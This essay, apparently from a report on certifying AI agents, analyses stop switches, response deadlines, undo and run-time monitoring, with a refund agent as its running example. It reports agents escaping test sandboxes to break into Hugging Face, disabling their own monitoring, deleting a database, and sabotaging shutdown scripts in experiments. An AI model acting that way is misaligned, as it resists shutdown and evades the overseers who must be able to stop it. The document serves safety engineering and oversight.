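β is the fraction of neutrons that arrive late, from the decay of fission products, and λ is the rate of that decay. With β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and ρ = 0.001, the period is about 69 seconds. The handbook suggests a λ of about 0.1 while power is rising, which would shorten it to 55 seconds. Either leaves time for control.

If every neutron were prompt, appearing at the moment of fission, the period would be the neutron lifetime divided by ρ. The example in *Key Characteristics of Delayed Neutrons* implies a lifetime of about 0.0001 seconds, which gives a period of 0.1 seconds. Power would then grow about 22,000-fold in one second if nothing else slowed it, compared with 1.5% for a 69-second period.

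Only 0.65% of the neutrons make this difference. They arrive about 13 seconds late on average, according to training slides from nuceng.ca, and while ρ is below β the chain reaction can't grow without them. Once ρ reaches β, prompt neutrons are enough, and power could rise by several thousand percent in less than a second, according to the handbook. No operator could react that quickly, so operators keep ρ far below β.

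A certifier could look for an equivalent slow step in an agent's work. Suppose the retailer holds card refunds overnight but lets the agent email gift codes that customers can spend at once. Most refunds might still go to cards, but a fraudster would ask for codes. The delay makes the deployment controllable only if it applies to every way the agent could cause harm.

### The refund agent's deadline

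Suppose the overseer takes eight minutes to notice wrong refunds, two to decide what to do and one to reach the switch, and the payment system takes another minute to respond. At full speed the agent pays out £8,000 a minute, so it could pay out £96,000 in those 12 minutes.

If the retailer can accept a loss of no more than £10,000, the whole response can take at most 75 seconds. A better alarm alone wouldn't achieve that, because even if it sounded instantly, the remaining four minutes of the response would put £32,000 at risk. The retailer would have to automate the stop or slow the agent down.

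A cap of four refunds a minute would limit the loss over a 12-minute response to £9,600. That is within the £10,000 limit, but leaves a margin of only 30 seconds. At three a minute, the loss would be £7,200, and it would stay within the limit even if the response took 16 minutes. The choice of cap depends on how well the retailer knows its response time, which it should measure in trials with its own overseers.

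A fixed daily cap on refunds would still apply however long the overseer took, but it wouldn't limit other harms, such as an email that reveals one customer's address to another. The certifier therefore has to find a separate deadline for each kind of harm. The refund loss grows steadily, but an agent that can use stolen credentials to gain more access may do most of its damage late, as in the runaway reaction.

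### How long failures go unnoticed

Some agents cause harm before anyone could respond. A coding agent wiped a company's database in 9 seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). Another deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). An overseer who responded in one minute, which is very fast by most standards, would have been too late to save the database and more than half of the files.

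Others go wrong unnoticed for much longer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* analysed 695 incidents from two public databases, including some in which supervision lapsed while the agent still performed as expected. Such databases can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet. The people affected may also have no way to intervene. When Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, the customers who lost access had never dealt with the agent.

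Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, measured these silent periods in one personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, during which every automatic indicator looked normal. People found about 70% of them by reading the system's output, although it had more than 4,000 automatic tests. In one case, a model turned a stray error message into a confident report about a crisis at another company, and the user received it as an ordinary news digest.

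Wu studied only silent failures, in a system with a single operator, so these figures don't show how long a typical fault lasts. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) used a broader set of 36 public incidents and classed 19 of them as silent. Ordinary alarms usually exposed infrastructure failures within minutes or hours, but one class of failure took months on average to detect. The false police tip, which went undetected for two months, was therefore not exceptional.

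The agent itself is unreliable at detecting faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognised a problem in about 91% of trials with an obvious fault, such as a timeout or a missing tool, but in about 59% of trials with a quiet fault, such as a tool returning a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked, so an overseer who relied on these reports would face many false alarms as well as missed faults.

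Diagnosis adds more time. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates faults in large computer networks. After accepting an alert, the system took a median of about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion, and 24 minutes in the slowest 5% or so of cases. The refund agent could pay out £120,000 in 15 minutes. A first useful hypothesis took a median of 7 minutes, so the retailer would do better to stop the agent on suspicion and diagnose the fault afterwards.

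Software can respond much faster to faults that somebody has foreseen. *AIR* (2026) separately measures how long its automatic system takes to confirm an incident, to contain and repair it, and to write a rule to prevent a recurrence. Confirmation took a small fraction of the agent's running time. But the timing starts when an existing rule is triggered, so it leaves out the silent period that dominated Wu's cases.

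### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that seeing a fault is different from acting on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the first sign came during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server. Agents went on to use the server as a message board, although they were supposed to work separately.

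An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand their significance. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had restored both the board and their internet access. On 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had high-level access to several groups of machines.

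OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and eight days after the break-in. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had already ended the attack, two days after detecting it, without knowing whose models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Much of the 68 days passed after someone had seen the warning signs, so that part of the delay was in deciding how to respond. A certifier who asked only how soon a monitor raises an alarm would miss it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has also set a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

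That rule limits the decision time and makes stopping the default. With a day's warning, a 30-minute limit would have been short enough to protect Hugging Face. The refund agent, at full speed, would pay out another £240,000 in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

### Delay, staged release and undo

People can't respond much faster, so the retailer may find it easier to give them more time, for example by holding each refund for 24 hours before paying it. If a fault lasted 13 hours, like the shortest of Wu's silent failures, the retailer would lose no money as long as the overseer cancelled the held payments. If it lasted 60 days, the retailer would still have paid out 59 days of refunds. The retailer therefore also needs a check during those 24 hours, such as a person reading a sample of the refunds. The delay also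 makes honest customers wait a day longer.

The retailer could release a new version of the agent in stages, giving it only some of the complaints at first. If that limited the agent to two refunds a minute, the retailer would risk at most £4,800 during a 12-minute response. It could raise the rate as evidence accumulated, but it would learn little from a quiet first week about an unusual fraud that hadn't yet occurred.

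Being able to undo an agent's actions extends the deadline for intervening, because it makes harm reversible. Some systems borrow a method from databases that pairs each step with one that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which prepares the compensating steps when it plans the work and carries them out in reverse order if something fails. If something failed after the refund agent had reserved a replacement vase and then changed an order, the software would restore the order before releasing the vase.

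*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a situation exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An accidental change to an internal note on an order can meet all three. A paid refund doesn't, because the retailer needs the customer or the bank to return the money, and the customer may have spent it.

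Undoing an agent's action late can also cause new harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and another person then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state, but also erased that person's work. A certifier should therefore ask for recovery to be tested both immediately after a mistake and after other people have continued working.

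Few systems that run continuously can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that even fewer systems could reverse outside effects such as payments. It points out that an agent has to record, when it acts, the information needed to reverse the action later. If the refund agent's log doesn't link each payment to the complaint and instructions behind it, the retailer may not know which payments to reverse after discovering a forged notice.

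### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions cause harm as soon as the agent carries them out, so t_harm is zero. If the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can delete its copy of the email, but the stranger still has the address. Deleting data is also irreversible if no backup exists. A backup the agent can access may not help, since the agent could delete that too.

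Copying is harder to notice because the original stays in place. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories and were able to read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Replacing a stolen password makes the copy useless, although the thief may already have used it. A company can't do the same for copied code or personal data.

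Waghmare and Sufi grade agents' tools from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders and anything the software doesn't recognise. Of the 536 tools they graded, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are in R4. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of these draft grades, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed the same and 67 went up. A certifier should therefore treat such a grade as a claim to test in the deployment itself.

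No response after the event can meet the time criterion for these actions, so any check has to come first. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the earlier state before any destructive action and requiring a person's approval for irreversible outside actions. But when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless tasks through their software, it would have generated 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per task. At that rate, the refund overseer would soon approve requests without reading them.

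The retailer could reduce the number of requests by narrowing what the agent can send. If most customers need only a confirmation or a request for a photograph, software can fill in a fixed template with the amount and order number and send it immediately to the address on the order. Only the messages that the agent wrote itself would then have to wait for the overseer to read them.

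## Stopping, overriding and taking back control

A fast response doesn't help if the stop command doesn't work. Engineers who build stops for dangerous machines, such as rockets, therefore specify them in advance. The stop has to work independently of the machine and leave it in a defined fallback state, and the builder has to state how reliable the stop is. These requirements also make sense for AI agents, but an agent, unlike a rocket, might act to prevent the stop.

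### Flight termination

Many rockets carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks up the vehicle if it veers off course. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States, and its rules base the system's required reliability on the harm a failure could do. The current rules in the eCFR, the government's regularly updated edition of federal regulations, measure that harm as conditional expected casualties. This is the average number of casualties expected in areas the operator doesn't control if a particular failure happens.

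| Conditional expected casualties | Reliability of the safety system |
|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | 0.999 at 95% confidence |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.900 at 95% confidence, under draft guidance |
| 0.001 or less | No system required |

The middle figure comes from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), which offers it as one acceptable way to comply. The stricter figure is older and appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), in launch rules that the current rule has replaced. All licensing has come under the current rule since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

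Because the measure assumes the failure has already happened, an operator can't justify a weaker termination system by showing that its rocket rarely fails. Ground Based Space Matters' *The FAA Requires both Positive Safety Controls and Risk Caps* (2017) explains that the older rules worked similarly, since meeting the limits on public risk was not grounds for waiving a termination requirement. By the same reasoning, a retailer whose refund agent seldom makes mistakes would still need a working off switch.

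The 0.999 figure applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and any equipment on the ground. If a stop needs both, and each just meets the requirement, the whole chain works with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. The refund agent's stop also has at least two parts, the overseer's console and the payment system that has to reject the agent's credentials, so a certifier should ask for the reliability of the whole chain.

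By the zero-failure formula used for driver trials, it would take 2,995 successful stops in a row to support a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence through testing alone. Nobody can destroy that many rockets, so the rule requires a "design reliability", which engineers estimate by analysing how each part might fail. Under the draft guidance for the less strict system, they support this estimate with several kinds of test. They expose sample components, which never fly, to harsher conditions than they expect in flight, then check the parts that will fly and test the entire system before launch.

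Reliability here includes both stopping a faulty rocket and not destroying a healthy one by mistake. The guidance also requires analysts to assign zero reliability to a termination system that can't survive the conditions in which it might have to act. A stop switch that runs on the same server as the agent should likewise have a reliability of zero for any fault that crashes the server.

The information used to decide whether to stop a system should also be independent of that system. The older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) let operators use data from a rocket's guidance system to decide on termination only after an independent tracking source had validated it. Otherwise, a single fault could send the rocket off course and also make the data show it on course. Similarly, a single fault could make the refund agent act wrongly and then describe its actions as correct in its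 own summary.

The current rule requires an abort when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit. If further flight could cross a limit, the rule also requires an abort when the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system or when the tracking data have become invalid, even though the rocket may still be on course. The retailer could likewise stop its agent as soon as the agent tries to change its own safeguards, without waiting for a wrong refund.

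### Emergency stops on machines

Stopping a machine immediately can be less safe than stopping it gradually, so IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which may leave a heavy blade spinning. A category 1 stop keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled standstill, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards, so it can't serve as an emergency stop. Revoking the refund agent's credentials immediately resembles category 0, and letting it finish the current refund first resembles category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its credentials valid resembles category 2, and a fault could restart the agent.

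### An international specification for AI

In April 2024, two international standards bodies published TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It treats controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, including software. An AI system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

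- It can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

These conditions resemble observability and controllability in Kalman's theory, but they are much looser, since they ask only for observable states and working commands.

A state is a stage of the system's operation, and designers must choose which stages to distinguish. TS 8200 recommends that each state mean something to the business, last long enough for tests, be visible to qualified staff, and be reachable through defined operations. The retailer might distinguish "working", "finishing the current refund", "stopped" and "handed over to staff". If its software had only "on" and "off" states, an overseer couldn't tell an agent that had stopped cleanly from one that had stopped halfway through a payment.

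TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain one. If the overseer presses the switch and can't tell whether the agent has stopped, the deployment is therefore in an unsafe state, even if the agent has stopped. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because of a broken connection. This definition fits a system that has lost its connection better than an agent that receives an instruction to stop and keeps going.

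Stopping an agent often means someone else has to take over its work. ISO/IEC call this control transfer and divide it into engagement, in which the new controller takes over the points where control is possible, and disengagement, in which the old controller releases them. If an employee starts on a complaint before the agent has released it, both may pay the customer, but if the agent releases it too early, nobody deals with it.

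Transferring control also takes resources such as time and energy, and can have effects outside the system. Suppose the agent has 40 complaints open when the overseer stops it. If an employee needs three minutes to work out what has happened in each, reviewing them all would take two hours. The agent may also be unable to tell whether an order comes from an authorised person, and the employee may not know which payments have gone through.

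TS 8200 also covers verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. A switch could pass verification by revoking credentials within the specified ten seconds but fail validation because ten seconds is too long to prevent the harm.

TS 8200 leaves many important decisions to its user. It applies to organisations of every kind and doesn't assume who should be in charge. A transfer of control should ideally occur within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits", but the retailer has to decide how many seconds is reasonable. It also has to decide which consequences are unwanted and therefore which states are safe. Without seeing those choices, a certifier would learn little from a claim that a deployment follows TS 8200.

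### What has to stop

An agent is more than one running program, so closing the program may leave much of its work going.

| Part of the deployment | How it may continue | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Other software restarts it automatically | A way to disable restarts |
| Credentials | A copy elsewhere still works | Revocation by the system that accepts them |
| Sub-agents | They run separately and may have their own credentials | A complete list, and a way to revoke all their access |
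| Queued jobs | Other systems send payments or emails already scheduled | A way to cancel jobs in those systems |
| Half-finished transactions | One record has changed and a matching one hasn't | A way to finish or reverse each one |

Credentials are usually the best place to start, because revoking them can block many routes at once. But some systems accept a token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 10:00 and the overseer revokes it at 10:10. If the payment system doesn't check, a sub-agent with a copy could keep issuing refunds for another 50 minutes. At 40 refunds a minute, that is 2,000 refunds worth up to £400,000 if no daily cap applies. Tokens that last one minute would reduce the maximum to £8,000, as long as the overseer can also stop the agent from getting new ones.

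OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers using its models, shows how limited an automatic stop can be. OpenAI's system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can block a conversation that looks wrong. Whether it does so depends on how the developer's software sends requests. With some settings, OpenAI can recognise a continued conversation and block it, but with others it can only send an alert. The system does not cover requests sent through a different interface. Two retailers could therefore use the same model and have different stop functions without realising it.

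Even where blocking is available, an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and the block doesn't undo it. An alert may show that OpenAI has registered a block, but not that execution has stopped. The developer's own software has to stop sending actions and must not automatically retry the blocked work. OpenAI tells developers to check their own task and tool records. For the refund agent, the best evidence that the stop worked is that the payment system rejects a payment attempted afterwards.

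The agent must also be unable to change the switch or the monitor that triggers it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A certifier can check for this before deployment by listing who and what may edit the monitoring software, the restart settings and the credentials. If the agent's account is on any of those lists, the stop isn't independent of the agent.

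### Why halting midway may not be safe

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £80 and then marks the complaint as settled. If the overseer stops it between those two steps, the complaint stays open, and an employee who takes over may pay the customer again. If the agent marks the complaint as settled first and is stopped before it pays, the customer doesn't get the money, and there is no open complaint to remind the retailer to pay.

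Databases avoid this problem with transactions, sets of related operations that take effect either completely or not at all. TS 8200 includes this property, called atomicity, in its definition of a transaction. But the retailer usually can't put the payment system, the order database and the mail server inside one transaction, because they are separate systems. It can instead give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject any second payment with the same number. An employee could then safely repeat the step after a stop.

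The retailer could also build a category 1 stop. On the overseer's command, software outside the agent would block new refunds, give the current one five seconds to finish, and then revoke the credentials. The retailer would risk at most one more refund of £200, but its records would be cleaner. The time limit has to be outside the agent's control, or a faulty agent could keep a transaction open indefinitely.

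The eCFR similarly requires rocket operators to design their safety limits so that an abort doesn't expose the public to more collective risk than continued flight would. If breaking up a rocket would scatter debris over a city that the rocket would otherwise pass safely, the limits shouldn't trigger an abort there. Late in a flight, an operator may no longer have to abort to protect against high-consequence events if the rocket can still complete a useful mission, aborting would not materially reduce the danger, and no key safety events remain.

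Some agents' work calls for similar exceptions. An agent moving customer records between databases might leave thousands of customers in neither database if it stopped halfway. The certifier should ask the developer to identify in advance the stretches of work that are unsafe to interrupt, and to show whether finishing, reversing or freezing the work does the least harm in each. The developer also needs to show that the agent can't stay in such a stretch for long, since the overseer can't safely stop it then.

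### Would an agent accept being stopped?

A hard stop works whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent can't interfere with it. If the agent can delete the stop command, hide its activity or persuade the overseer to wait, whether the stop works also depends on the agent's incentives. Researchers have analysed those incentives mathematically, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions used.

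Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied the problem in *The Off-Switch Game*, from 2017. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action has a value U to the person, but the robot is unsure what U is. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows U and allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, because the person removes every bad outcome. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

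E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This advantage is never negative, so a robot that wants what the person wants has no reason to bypass the switch. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the refund agent estimates that a refund has a 70% chance of being worth £10 to the retailer in goodwill and a 30% chance of costing it £20. Paying immediately is worth £1 on average, and waiting for a perfect overseer to decide is worth £7. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth £7 − £13e, which is better than paying immediately if the overseer is wrong less than about 46% of the time.

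If the agent becomes 99% sure that the refund is good, paying is worth £9.70 and waiting is worth £9.90 − £10.10e, so the agent gains by waiting only if the overseer's error rate e is below about 2%. The agent has less incentive to accept control as it grows more confident or trusts the overseer less.

The main reply is that this confidence may come from the designers' mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a robot may disobey if its designers got its reward function or initial beliefs wrong. An overseer most needs the switch when the robot is confident and wrong. Garber, Subramani and colleagues later found, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may do best to avoid shutdown if it knows things the person doesn't. An overseer who watches several agents at once will often lack information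 that the agents have.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked instead whether agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward would learn from repeated interruptions to avoid being interrupted. In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it loses the reward for the outdoor work. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going outside.

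Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it would eventually learn without them. Q-learning, a common learning method, can have this property because it estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if an interruption forced it, so its estimates become biased. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

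Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for these two methods assume a limited set of situations that the agent visits again and again, and interruptions that leave it enough chances to explore. The result holds only in the limit of endless learning, and it covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model that has never been interrupted may still work out from its instructions that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Training that is safe in their sense wouldn't prevent that reasoning.

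In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that pursue goals competently and have a shutdown button. The theorems show that if such agents' preferences meet some apparently harmless conditions, they will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents, which care more about later outcomes, will sacrifice more.

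It is hard to make an agent indifferent to when it is stopped. In a simplified example, an agent is indifferent between stopping at noon after 100 correct refunds and stopping at five o'clock after 300. It also prefers 110 refunds by noon to 100 by noon. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer stopping at noon after 110 refunds to stopping at five after 300, which gives it a reason to bring about the earlier stop. Designers could adjust the values to restore indifference, but any further small improvement to either option would end the indifference again.

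One important assumption is completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes giving up this assumption. An agent could then have preferences among runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Completing ten more refunds by noon would give it no reason to prefer a run ending at noon to one ending at five o'clock. The difficulty is training a capable agent to have such preferences and to keep them in situations unlike its training.

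Present language models may also not have preferences consistent enough for the theorems to apply. That would weaken the prediction that they will resist, without showing that they will comply. A certifier still has to test the actual model or remove its ability to interfere.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. Each model had to solve simple math problems by running commands on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could find and edit the shutdown program, and some models replaced it with one that did nothing.

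OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. A 7% failure rate would still be far too high for an emergency stop.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also permit a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. They repeated the experiment with a prompt that explicitly gave the shutdown priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They concluded that confusion about priorities explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

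Palisade then ran a larger set of tests, which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. The tests included more than 100,000 runs with 13 models and varied the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Clearer instructions often helped, but some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, up to 97% of the time in one condition. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative rules.

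The retests partly support the objection, because unclear priorities explain much of the original result but not all of the resistance across models and prompts. An agent's motive matters less to a certifier than its behaviour, since an agent that disables its switch to finish some arithmetic is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive. The models date from 2025 and worked on artificial tasks, so the percentages don't predict what a current refund agent would do.

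The experiments also depended on the model having access to the program that carried out the shutdown, a design no rocket engineer would accept. Moving that program to a computer the model can't access would have prevented this kind of sabotage, however obedient the model was. The model might still try to avoid shutdown in other ways, such as copying its work elsewhere, so the certifier has to check for those too.

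### ControlBench

Li and colleagues define controllability as requiring an agent to yield to explicit signals, and they built ControlBench to test whether agents do so. It contains 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or tampering with trusted software. Each task combines an objective, a safety or control condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for failure. The researchers generated candidate tasks using methods for getting round models' safeguards, including role play and disguising tasks as harmless. A language model filtered the candidates, and people revised and selected the final set.

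The tests used agents built with the OpenClaw software and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model. An agent was counted as failing to yield if it continued towards the forbidden goal despite the control condition.

| Setting | Overall failure rate | Gathering internal information | Establishing lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| With publicly available safety skills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
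| With automated skill selection | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The added safeguards made little difference. If each set of 900 runs were an independent sample, the fall from 0.63 to 0.58 would be barely larger than chance usually produces, and the fall to 0.59 could well be due to chance.

These rates are a doubtful measure of obedience to a stop order. The tasks are adversarial from the start, so a model that recognised and refused harmful requests would score well even if it ignored every stop command during legitimate work. Conversely, an agent that fell for a clever disguise might score badly but still stop immediately when its real overseer told it to. The control condition is also in the agent's task description, whereas a real stop order would normally come from an authorised person while the agent was working.

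The scoring is also broad. An agent can fail by attempting a prohibited tool call, continuing to plan after a stop signal, or giving enough detail in text for someone else to pursue the goal. That detail may be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the agent would be hard to stop. The overall rate therefore mixes susceptibility to manipulation, harmful advice and failure to stop.

Li and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and then continued towards the forbidden goal by another route. An agent's reply that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has, so testers judging interruptibility should count the actions it takes after the order to stop.

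In a more direct test, the testers would give the refund agent ordinary complaints and order it to stop at unpredictable moments, including during a payment and while sub-agents were working. They would send the order through the channel the overseer will use in deployment. In some runs they would rely only on the agent to obey, and in others they would also use the hard stop. They would then count the payments and emails that went out after the order and compare the records to find half-finished work. They would also need runs without a stop order, because an agent that kept abandoning complaints by itself could otherwise appear obedient.

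## Monitoring and limiting an agent while it runs

A stop switch works only if someone uses it in time, and the refund overseer may need 12 minutes. Software can check each action before it takes effect. Engineers already do this for machines too complex to verify, using a method called run-time assurance. A simple, verified monitor checks the complex controller's actions, and a simple fallback takes over when the controller is about to do something unsafe.

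### A complex controller with a simple guard

The system repeats four steps, often many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where the action would lead, and whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If it couldn't, a switch blocks the action and the fallback takes over.

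The monitor has to look ahead because the fallback takes time and space to work. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to start braking once a wall is less than 3 metres away. At 4 metres per second, that distance grows to 10 metres.

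The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s so that engineers could install new control software on a working machine without endangering it. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. Its normal flight controller was sophisticated new software that flew the aircraft better, while its secondary controller used the older 747's control laws, which engineers understood better.

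The standards body ASTM International turned the approach into a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. It first covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The practice is for functions, possibly including machine learning, that engineers can't assure by the usual methods. It surrounds such a function with a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it.

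The best-known record comes from the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. In this case, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path would only just clear the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

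The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions with the ground. It therefore pulls up later than almost any pilot would. In 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer credited it with saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are strong evidence that a narrow automatic override can work in service, though they don't show how often the system would fail. The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because it stays still and has been mapped.

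### The barrier condition

The monitor doesn't have to choose between allowing an action and switching to the fallback. It can also adjust the action, and one way to calculate the adjustment uses a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The monitor allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach. If it starts inside the region and the monitor can always find an action that meets the condition, it never leaves. The safe region is then a controlled invariant set.

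Suppose a cart is x metres along a track with a wall at 10 metres, and the controller sets its speed u directly. Let h = 10 − x. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α(10 − x)

With α = 0.5 per second, the cart's speed limit towards the wall is 3 metres per second when x is 4, 1 metre per second when x is 8, and zero at the wall. If the controller commands 2 metres per second towards the wall, the monitor leaves the command unchanged at x = 4 and halves it at x = 8.

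A real cart can't change speed instantly, so engineers would have to include its braking distance in h. Finding a suitable h is often the hardest part of the work. The proof also holds only while the machine moves as the equations predict, so the cart might still slide into the wall on a wet floor.

The same condition can apply to the refund agent's daily cap of £20,000. Since payments happen one at a time, the condition limits each payment to a fixed share γ of h, the money left under the cap. If γ is 1, this is the ordinary cap. If γ is 0.01, the agent can pay at most £200 at a time at the start of the day but only £100 once half the money has gone, so a customer owed £150 would then have to wait. The lower limit adds no safety, because the payment software can stop exactly at the cap. Gradual slowing is useful for things that take time to stop, such as carts, or payments that another system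 processes after a delay.

### What the certifier has to prove

Run-time assurance appeals to certifiers because the proof doesn't have to cover the complex controller. They need evidence that the monitor acts early enough, that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, and that the controller can't interfere with either. The proof stays valid if the controller changes, as long as the monitor, the fallback and their surroundings don't.

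Enforcing a limit in software can greatly reduce the testing an agent needs. Suppose a certifier wants to show that no more than one refund in 100,000 exceeds £200. Testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 refunds, none of them over £200, to support that claim at 95% confidence, according to the zero-failure formula used for driver trials. The retailer would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. If the payment software enforces the limit, the certifier can instead check the few lines of code that compare each refund with the limit, and confirm that the agent has no other way to pay.

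The proof covers only the property that the monitor enforces. An agent that pays every fraudster £199 stays within the limit.

### How many rules can software enforce?

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how much of an agent's rulebook ordinary code can enforce. They call such code a symbolic guardrail. It applies fixed logic to the agent's attempted actions, whereas a neural guardrail uses another AI model to judge them. A neural guardrail can make a violation less likely but can't rule it out.

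They first reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent security and safety. In 49, the designers gave the agent no security or safety rules and expected it to follow common sense. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated rules precise enough to check, and two of those gave rules for individual tasks instead of for the agent as a whole. The five with general rules all concerned agents with a narrow job, so they give more reason to think precise rules can be written for a refund agent than for an assistant that can do anything on a computer.

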